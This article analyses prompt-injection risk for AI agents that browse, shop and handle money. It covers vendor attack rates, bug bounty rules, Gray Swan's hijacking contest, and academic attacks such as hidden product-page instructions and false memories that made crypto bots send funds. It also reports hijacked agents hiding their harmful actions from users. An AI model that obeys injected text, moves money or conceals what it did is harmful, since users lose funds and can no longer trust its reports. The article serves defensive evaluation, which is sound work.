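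Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives another figure, less than 0.08%, for the older model Opus 4.8 in internal tests that combine known techniques. The page warns that the risk "is not zero" and that new kinds of attack may succeed.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 had resisted attack in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. A perfect score can't establish that an agent is safe. If an attack had a 2% chance of success in each scenario, and the tester tried each one once, there would still be about one chance in fourteen of seeing no successes. Real attackers also choose their scenarios. The same article reports a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

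Results for one kind of agent don't apply to another, even when both use the same model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, which is closer to what a browser agent does, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time despite the safeguards.

Anthropic runs most of these tests and decides how to report them, though it collects attacks from external red-teamers and public contests, including one that OpenAI also supported. The University of Washington team, however, tested Claude for Chrome by its own rules. Its main findings concern what the agent can reach inside a page, which an attack success rate would not measure.

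### What happened to the block on financial sites

By December 2026, the safety page still listed adult content and piracy among the blocked sites, but no longer listed financial services. Anthropic now wrote that Claude "asks for permission" on financial sites. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, in a version from a month earlier, still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories that Claude blocks by default. Most likely, the company relaxed the block and didn't update every help page. A customer who read only the troubleshooting page would believe that the agent could not open their bank's site, when a single click might give it access.

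Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the agent from making purchases, financial transactions or trades, whatever permissions the user has granted. This rule is stricter than the pilot's, which let the agent buy things if the user confirmed. The safety page makes the rule slightly less clear, because it holds the user responsible for any "purchases or financial transactions" the agent carries out.

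The guide doesn't explain how Anthropic enforces the ban on payments, so it's unclear how firmly the ban holds. The same list forbids the agent to give investment advice or to complete instructions from emails and web content. No simple software lock can enforce that last rule, because an injection succeeds when the agent follows instructions from web content. At least part of the list must therefore describe how Anthropic has trained the model to behave, or what its classifiers look for. If Anthropic enforces the ban on payments in the same way, an attack that defeats the model and the classifiers would also defeat the ban.

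At general release, the agent also began approving its own actions by default when the classifier rated them safe. Users can switch back to approving each step by hand, and Anthropic suggests considering this for work that involves money. Users can also choose a mode called "Skip all approvals", which has no automatic checks on the agent's actions.

Anthropic said it made the agent generally available and let it act with fewer interruptions because its defences had improved. Its help pages don't give a reason for the change to financial sites, and none of its published rates is specific to attacks on those sites. The company restricted access while the scores were bad and loosened the restrictions after they improved, but it stated no threshold for doing so. It still "strongly" advises customers not to use the agent to manage financial accounts or investments, and recommends a separate browser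 profile that isn't logged in to a bank.

That advice makes sense even if nobody can hijack a payment. The agent works from screenshots, so a balance or account number visible in one of its tabs becomes part of the conversation. Side-panel sessions are saved and can be opened on the user's other devices. A newer arrangement lets the password manager 1Password fill in a login without showing Claude the password. This prevents the model from leaking the password, but the agent still has access to the account once the login succeeds.

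### OpenAI's refusals and watch mode

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers, and the company trained it to decline banking transactions. It handed control to the user when a site required a password or card details, and it was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order. On particularly sensitive sites, including email and financial services, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise it closely.

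ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, still refused to make bank transfers and kept a supervised mode for some sensitive tasks. The agent in Atlas, released that October, worked in the user's own browser, where a banking session might already be open. OpenAI had it pause on financial sites to check that the user was watching. These protections were of the same type as Operator's nine months earlier, although the agent now had much more direct access to the user's money.

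Trained refusals and user supervision are weaker than a working blocklist. A prompt injection can override a trained refusal, and supervision depends on the user recognizing a wrong click in time. Unlike Anthropic's block, supervision also requires constant attention, so the user saves little effort by using an agent. People may soon stop watching closely, particularly if the agent has worked well many times before.

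OpenAI's publications on Atlas also make it hard to tell how well the protections worked. Its December 2025 account of the automated attacker gave no success rates that readers could compare with Anthropic's. In November, Anthropic had written that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. A month later, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found strategies that its human red-teamers had missed. These findings are compatible, since an automated attacker can find attacks that humans miss without being better overall, and a company that wants to know how an agent might fail has reason to use both methods.

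Better scores in 2026 have not disproved OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic, which has the best published figures, still calls the problem "a moving target". Developers can decide what an agent may do today without settling whether a complete solution is possible, and neither company presented its browser agent as ready to move money between bank accounts unsupervised.

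### Bank records without the power to pay

Both companies also offer a more limited way to work with people's finances, using read-only access to their bank data. ChatGPT added a read-only bank link in May 2026, and Anthropic released a test version of a similar product in November. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, reports that Anthropic's version is open to paying subscribers in the United States and that its Plaid connection is also read-only. Claude can see up to two years of transactions.

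This limit is harder to bypass than a trained refusal, because injected text can't add a payment function that the connection lacks. Customers also don't need to give the assistant their banking password. Keverenge notes that Bank of America had recently warned its customers against doing that.

If a hostile payment reference redirects the assistant, whether data leaks depends on what else the assistant can do in that session. If it can also open web pages or send messages, it can pass the records on, even though the bank connection works as designed. A security test of the bank connection alone would miss this.

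The outside help OpenAI reported at launch came from finance professionals and concerned the quality of ChatGPT's advice. Customers can't tell from it whether anyone had tried to steal the records, or what happened if they did.

Press criticism has focused more on what the companies might do with the data. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* points out that OpenAI applies a user's existing data settings to financial conversations, so users who have never changed those settings are letting OpenAI train its models on them. Anthropic has promised not to train on conversations inside its finance section, though a user's ordinary settings apply to anything they share with Claude elsewhere. Anthropic also emphasises that the section has no adverts or sponsored recommendations. These policies are worth comparing before linking an account, but a company with an excellent privacy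 policy could still have an assistant that is easy to hijack.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of some of these hijacks. Its existing bounty for conventional security flaws had rewarded 409 reports since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new one accepts reports that don't meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. A hijack may not meet that definition, because an agent can obey a stranger's email while every program involved works as its programmers intended.

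OpenAI (2026) lists three kinds of agent problem that qualify. In the kind most relevant to bank customers, an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The researcher must reproduce the behaviour at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's own website, and of other potentially harmful actions if the report shows "plausible and material harm".

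Jailbreaks, in which the user persuades the model to break its maker's rules, for instance by inventing a story in which the rules don't apply, are out of scope. For an agent with access to money, this exclusion is mostly sensible, since a user who gets their own assistant to be rude isn't stealing from anyone. The distinction is less clear when an attacker puts the same tricks into a web page for someone else's agent to read. Under OpenAI's wording, that should count as a hijack because the text comes from a third party and the victim is someone other than the attacker. OpenAI also runs occasional private bounties for certain jailbreaks, such as those related to biological weapons.

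The 50% rule helps staff who receive a large number of reports check them quickly. Language models are partly random, so an agent may do something odd once and never again. A hijack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but if it works one time in ten, staff would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

An attack that fails nine times in ten would fall far short of the bounty's threshold, but it can still be very profitable. If a criminal emails it to many people and 10,000 of their agents read it, about 1,000 agents will be hijacked, and sending the emails costs almost nothing. Spam and phishing already work this way, with a low success rate and a huge number of attempts.

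The criminal can also try the same person repeatedly. If each of ten hostile messages had an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick is more likely to resist a similar one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for strong attacks on that model: 4.7% succeeded with a single attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

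OpenAI's threshold applies to a single attack repeated many times, while the attack success rates that Anthropic publishes are averages over many different attacks. An average of 23.6% could mean that about a quarter of the attacks worked every time, and each of those would qualify for the bounty, or that every attack worked about a quarter of the time, and none would qualify. A user who meets one attack at random faces the same average risk in both cases, but outsiders would have a financial incentive to report problems only in the first.

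OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher must make or under which settings. These details matter when the company keeps retraining the agent, because an attack that works 60% of the time on Monday might work 40% of the time after an update on Tuesday. A fairer rule for rare but serious hijacks might accept a lower success rate if the researcher supplied recordings of enough attempts and the hijack led to a payment or a stolen bank statement. OpenAI does leave some room for this, since it may reward flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and the company can take discrete steps to fix them.

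The requirement for discrete steps could exclude some of the more important findings, because a weakness that comes from the design of the whole product, like the one in the Washington team's rejected report on Atlas, may not have a discrete fix. Researchers therefore have more reason to look for one reliable trick, which the company can block, than to study why such tricks keep working.

Agents often reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenAI also requires tests of MCP risks to comply with the terms of any third party involved, so researchers still need a bank's permission to test payments under the bounty. Without that permission, they would have to build an imitation of the bank's service.

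Microsoft and Google also decide which AI flaws to pay for largely by their consequences. Google opened a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025, covering the theft of sensitive information and "rogue actions", in which an attack changes a victim's account or data. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and objectionable answers through the feedback tools in its products instead. On its severity scale for AI flaws, Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data or acts on their behalf as critical if it needs no click from the victim, and one step less serious if it does. Microsoft doesn't count attacks that affect only the attacker's own session.

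Microsoft's scale works quite well for scams, because every extra click gives the victim a chance to notice, but less well for agents. The victim in Brave's example clicked once, to ask for a summary, which is an ordinary use of the product and gave no hint that anything was wrong. Written rules also leave a lot to the judgment of the person who reads the report. Microsoft and Google reached opposite verdicts on Cato Networks' web-address trick.

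## A public competition to hijack agents: what attack rates mean

The attack rates that developers report are hard to compare because each company tests in its own way. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies did not share a standard test for prompt injection. A public competition avoids this problem because the same crowd attacks every company's model in the same scenarios, and one organiser decides what counts as a success.

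The security firm Gray Swan held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to design it, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on the scoring. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. 8,648 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

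### An earlier and broader contest

Gray Swan had run a bigger competition with AISI in the spring of 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times. In some of these cases, the agents carried out illicit financial actions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs helped raise the prize pool to $171,800, and Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people.

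In that contest, the attacker could also be the user. In one example, someone chatting with a medical assistant gets it to open another patient's records. This kind of attack is a concern for a bank whose chatbot can see every customer's account. The later Arena allowed only indirect prompt injection, which matters more to someone with a personal agent.

### What counted as a success

Each of the Arena's 41 scenarios started with an ordinary request and a conversation already under way. The participant wrote the text for one slot in something the agent was about to read, such as an email, a product review or a code file. In 18 scenarios the agent used software tools, including some for shopping and finance. In 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

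To count as successful, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's final reply to the user. In one shopping scenario, the user asks for a five-star review, but the hijacked assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted five stars. With a payment, this concealment gives the thief time. A user who has read that the electricity bill is paid will probably not check where the money went until the supplier complains. Many agents keep a record of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

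The competition used two judges to decide whether an attack had worked. One was a program that compared the agent's actions with the target action. The other was a language model that read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. Most scenarios used both judges, but seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The organisers took the threshold of 7 from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

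The concealment rule makes the headline rates lower than the rates of actual harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action only about a quarter of the time, so its 0.5% implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The true figures may be higher, because participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging and had little reason to submit one that revealed the attack. For a bank account, 16% and 2% are probably the more useful numbers, since a thief may not care whether the agent discloses a transfer that can't be reversed.

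### Who paid and who sees the attacks

The prize pool was $40,000. Participants saw the models under random false names, so they could not deliberately target a particular company. They could choose which model to attack, however, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The results therefore depend heavily on those people's skills and habits.

Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI and CAISI received everything. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency will use the data to improve its security tests. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. None of those attacks worked on any closed model, so outsiders can rebuild the test but can't check the attacks that beat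 Claude or ChatGPT. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing those would also have helped criminals.

Gray Swan has ties to the companies whose models it tests. Forbes' Bosnian edition, in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that it trains its security products on data from its contests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic proposed the Arena, commented on its design and came out best. The false names and the automated check on the agent's actions make it hard to see how anyone could have rigged the ranking, but a sponsor can still influence which scenarios and conditions a contest includes.

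In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a test for indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, has full editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. This arrangement is better than a sponsored contest, although the companies Gray Swan ranks are still its customers.

### Which models fell, and to what

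Attacks succeeded most often when the agent used tools (4.82%), less often when it operated a screen (3.13%) and least often when it wrote code (2.51%). Some models differed a lot from this pattern. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen, and Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable when operating a screen (1.1%) than when using tools (0.6%).

The coding scenarios came from real working sessions, while the tool scenarios relied partly on simulated replies. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the attack rate was lower for coding because the real sessions looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, a more realistic test would be most likely to change the results for tools and screens, which are the closest to banking and shopping.

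There is no separate rate for payments because the results are broken down by type of agent, not subject. In the closest published example, a user asks an agent to buy a particular coffee on Amazon, and the product page contains a note urging it to pick the three-pack instead of the single pack. The agent ignored the note in that run, but the trick is realistic because an attacker who sells the coffee would profit from it without needing access to anyone's bank account.

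More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all 13 models, the attack success rate correlated only weakly with the score on a hard science test, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly the same science score, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time, just over half the rate for Gemini. How a company trains its models seems to affect their safety more than how capable they are.

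The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. One family of almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who can break the most resistant model therefore has a good chance of breaking the others with very little extra work. Someone who practises on a free, weak model may learn nothing useful about attacking a strong one.

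### From a success rate to a risk

If each attempt on an agent has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the Arena, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. At 8.5%, the highest rate, the chance is 59% in ten attempts. On these assumptions, a persistent attacker can expect to beat either model, but needs about twenty times as many attempts against the more resistant one.

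Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded less often after ten and a hundred attempts than they would have if the attempts were independent, and newer models show the same pattern. Gray Swan turned attacks from an early 2026 round of the Arena into a fixed test, and Anthropic published the results for its own and other companies' models. The table compares the measured success rate after 15 attempts with the rate the formula predicts from a single attempt.

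| Model | One attempt, measured | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | About 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | About 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | About 38% | 20.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes each time because it applies an average rate to both easy and hard targets. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a screen without extra safeguards, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. It succeeded in only one, which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes. This attacker would therefore have endangered only users who do something like that one scenario, and those who do it every day would have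 faced a risk far higher than 0.54%.

Attackers also learn, which shifts the error in the opposite direction. In the Arena, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen and one other model came faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found a good strategy and reused it. After a discovery like that, the earlier failures are a poor guide to whether the next attempt will succeed.

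The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the true success rate when no attack succeeds. If that rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper confidence bound, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, where attackers had ten attempts at each. Counting all 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of about 0.23%. But attempts on the same scenario are not independent, so counting the 129 scenarios is safer and gives about 2.3%. That bound still holds only for attacks and scenarios like the ones in the test.

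The number of attempts depends partly on what counts as one. In the Arena, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it. The published rates divide successes by all tries, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing the same successes by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

### Why a contest rate is not a daily risk

A user's risk depends on how many hostile texts the agent reads and how often such texts work. The Arena measured only how often they work and did not try to estimate how many a typical agent reads. If an agent with a 0.5% attack success rate reads ten independent hostile texts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%.

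Several of the contest's conditions made hijacking easier than in real life. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a criminal who plants text on a public page usually knows neither. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, and most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that many products use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single-turn attack.

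That description is too reassuring, because the bound holds only for attackers about as good as the participants, and OpenAI has since built a better one, GPT-Red. Like the automated attacker OpenAI used on Atlas, GPT-Red is a language model trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI ran it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Arena, a test that outsiders also can't repeat. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

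Full knowledge of the target may not be essential either. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an experiment on another company's AI agent, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It got the price of one item cut to 50 cents, had an expensive new item listed at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. One machine in a friendly office is a small sample, but the attack did work on a live agent that handled sales.

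The Arena also allowed only one turn, in which the attacker planted a text and the agent responded. A real attacker could send a harmless email first and follow up a week later, or adjust the approach after seeing what the agent did.

Averaging over all attempts also understates the danger from an attack already known to work. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 includes thousands of failed drafts that a criminal would have no reason to use. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. Someone whose agent meets a proven attack, in the situation it was written for, therefore faces a risk closer to 50% than to 0.5%. But the repeat tests kept the original conversation, which favours the attacker, and a developer who has received the attack can train the next model to resist it.

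### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Contests like the Arena let attackers adjust to what they see, but many published defences have faced much easier tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

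The researchers tested automated attacks and also ran an online competition, in which people wrote prompt injections for simulated office-style tasks against ten models and five defences. A participant's attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, whereas an automated attack had to complete only the attacker's task. The top prize was $8,000, and each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack.

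Defences may still be useful despite the study's results, because a criminal may have less time and less knowledge of the defence than these researchers had, and a company can combine several defences so that an attack has to beat them all. But the study does confirm that a near-zero attack success rate means little if the testers only replayed old attacks. The Arena also included Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The organisers' collection contains 217 successful attacks on SecAlign and only 44 on Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign was tested in fewer scenarios because it can't process images.

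A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both copies. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

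That is a small test on deliberately difficult tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the larger collection contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks. Contests have the same problem, since Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates from its count. The Arena's 8,648 successes therefore represent fewer separate weaknesses, and a company that says it has fixed thousands of attacks may have fixed only a few weaknesses.

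### Can testing prove that an agent is safe?

Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. This applies even more strongly to language models, because a tester can list the allowed inputs to a simple form, but an agent may read any text that anyone can write. In the Arena, successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate until the competition ended.

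Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and writes that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in general, although blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. One of his readers objected that the paper he cited concerns jailbreaks and doesn't prove this, and that a different model design might keep instructions and data apart. The reader is right that current failures don't prove that every future design will fail. But the disagreement matters little to someone deciding about an agent today, because no test of existing models can rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

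Even so, defenders of testing can argue that it ranks products. The Arena's ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the Claude models again did best when the successful attacks were later rerun. The gaps are also large. In Anthropic's published comparison, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 43.9% against the weakest version of GPT-5.6. People who have already decided to use an agent are better off choosing by these results than by brand.

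Testing can also make attacks more expensive. In the Arena, participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. The ranking covers requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but the same approach would suit agents with access to money. If a hijack costs $5,000 to develop and the agent can spend at most $50, the criminal needs at least 100 victims to break even.

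A criminal may well find 100 victims, since copies of a working attack cost so little to send. Higher costs for attackers protect people best when an attack soon stops working, for example because the developer discovers it and retrains the model. They protect people less when one attack works across many products, as some did in the Arena. A low spending limit helps in both cases. Testers can also check much more conclusively that ordinary software enforces that limit than that a model will always refuse. Dziemian and colleagues, like David C, recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do instead of relying on the model's training alone.

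Rankings soon go out of date, so Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It includes unintended financial transactions among the harms that participants try to cause. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan announced a new challenge with $300,000 in prizes in its *Latest News*.

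Reflection also describes a three-week public bug bounty, sponsored with other labs, for indirect prompt injections against "production agent harnesses". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions and safeguards. The Arena left out most of this software, which determines whether a hijacked model can send a payment. A contest on complete products could give bank customers a more useful ranking if the organisers publish results for each product and say which safeguards were on.

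## Academic tests of agents that pay: Google's payment protocol and crypto wallets

Gray Swan's Arena results don't include a separate attack success rate for payments, but several academic groups have tested agents on purchases, trades and transfers. They mostly tested systems they had built themselves, with invented customers and play money. This let them attack every step between a user's request and the payment without needing a bank's permission, but their results may not apply to products in use.

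### How Google's protocol works

Online shops and banks assume that a person clicked the button to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases in which an agent does the shopping. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. AP2 relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital documents. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

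In the first version of AP2, a purchase with the user present goes roughly as follows.

1. The user asks a shopping agent for, say, running shoes. The agent records what it understood in an Intent Mandate, and the user confirms it.
2. The merchant's agent receives this mandate and puts together a cart. The merchant signs the resulting Cart Mandate, which commits it to supplying those goods at that price.
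3. The shopping agent asks a credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, how the user can pay. It receives a token that stands in for the card number.
4. The shopping agent prepares a Payment Mandate. The user reviews the cart and the payment on a trusted screen and approves them, and the user's device signs.
5. The merchant's payment processor uses the signed mandate to get the payment details from the credentials provider, then takes the payment. The bank can still ask the user for a further check, such as a one-time code.

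A later version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces the Cart Mandate with a Checkout Mandate and also covers purchases made while the user is away. For these purchases, the user signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent signs the final purchase. The merchant and the credentials provider check the purchase against the limits.

Version 0.2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Code that doesn't use a language model must run the approval screen and verify the mandates. Each payment also contains a hash of the checkout, a short string that changes if any detail of the checkout changes. A hijacked agent therefore can't get the user's approval for one cart and pay for another.

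The signatures prove that the merchant offered these goods at this price and that the user, or someone using their device, approved them. They don't show whether the agent chose the goods for good reasons, because AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants.

### An attack that leaves the signatures intact

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) attacked the stage before anyone signs. They attacked a shopping system they had built themselves, not a deployed service. They based it on the protocol's first version, used Google's developer kit, and ran it in an isolated environment with synthetic data. Its four agents (shopping, merchant, payment processor and credentials provider) all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

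Each trial used the same request for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, the system recommended suitable products. In the next ten, a dishonest merchant had hidden instructions in a product description, and the agent ranked that product first every time. Six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's wishes, for example on brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is harder to tell how much the hidden text mattered.

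In the last ten trials, a dishonest user tried to talk the system into revealing other customers' data. The system revealed data in two trials and partly attempted to in three more. In one of the leaks, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking it and fetched that person's data.

These percentages are rough because the trials were few. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and two out of ten with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

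The data leak is weaker evidence about AP2 than the ranking attack. The researchers' system let a language model decide whose records to open. A credentials provider that did the same would probably break version 0.2's rule that ordinary code must do the checking. The ranking attack is harder to prevent because the merchant doesn't forge a signature. Debi and colleagues conclude that a payment can be cryptographically valid without being what the user wanted.

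But the researchers measured which product came first, not how many people would have bought it. A user who is present still sees the shoes and the price before approving. This check would probably catch an absurd choice, but a plausible one might get through, since the user asked an agent to compare the products to avoid doing it themselves. If the user is away, a case the researchers did not test, a bad pair of shoes below the maximum price would satisfy the signed limits.

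AP2 is meant, among other things, to assure a merchant that an agent's request reflects the user's true intent. The signed cart only partly does this, and it may count against the user. The first version's guidance on disputes lists the signed cart as the key evidence if the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves them. *Whispers of Wealth* recommends filtering hostile text and having software outside the model check sensitive actions. It does not mention a response from Google.

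The card networks' schemes have a similar gap. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants tell recognised agents from unknown bots. Mastercard Agent Pay gives a registered agent a limited payment token in place of the card number. These checks make it harder to impersonate an agent or reuse a stolen card number, and the token's limits can reduce a loss. But an agent hijacked by a product page still has its genuine identity and a valid token, so passing both checks doesn't show that an agent can resist prompt injection.

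### False memories in crypto wallets

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that post on social media and trade cryptocurrency. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total, according to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation. Cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible, so a hijacked bot can cause a permanent loss.

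The researchers gave their own bot a wallet and an account on X. When a stranger's reply asked for a small sum, the bot sent it, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. ElizaOS keeps the wallet's private key away from the model. This protection worked as designed but did not prevent the theft, because the model could order a transfer without seeing the key.

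As a defence, the researchers labelled text from X as data and told the model not to follow harmful instructions in it. This stopped the simple attack but failed if the bot's owner had recently made a genuine transfer. ElizaOS stores conversations with all users across all apps in one database and feeds past exchanges back to the model. When that history included a genuine transfer, the bot treated the stranger's request as another one.

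An attacker can also invent that history. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent the bot a message containing a harmless question and false records of earlier conversations. The bot answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user later asked for a transfer on X, the bot sent the money to the researchers' address. In another experiment, they wrote a false entry directly into the database, which a real attacker could do only after breaking in. They ran both experiments on test networks.

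Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of simulated cryptocurrency tasks to measure how often such attacks work, and tested four models on it. The table gives the results for two of the models on 78 trading tasks. All three sets of instructions included labels on outside text.

| Model | Instructions | Tasks completed without attack | Success rate, hostile outside text | Success rate, false memories |
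|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 68 of 78 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Security warnings | 71 of 78 | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | Ask user to confirm | 11 of 78 | 4% | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Standard | 74 of 78 | 0.8% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Security warnings | 73 of 78 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ask user to confirm | 61 of 78 | 0.2% | 36% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted almost every instruction in outside text but followed about three-quarters of the false memories, so a tester who tried only ordinary prompt injection would have judged it nearly secure. The models are now old and the exact rates are a poor guide to current products, but the gap is a good reason to test an agent's memory separately.

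Telling the model to ask for confirmation helped most, but the model could ignore the instruction, and some of the false memories claimed that the user had already approved the action. The instruction also stopped GPT-4o from completing most of its tasks. The simulation may exaggerate this effect, because an agent that asks a question can't continue if nobody is there to answer.

The benchmark also did not test how often an attacker could plant a false memory. The researchers placed the false memories directly in the text that the model received, so the rates measure only how often a model acts on them.

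Retraining worked much better than instructions. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model, on examples that included false memories, and the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But they tested the retrained model only on simple, single-step tasks with a fixed set of 121 attacks, so the result is weak evidence of protection against an adaptive attacker.

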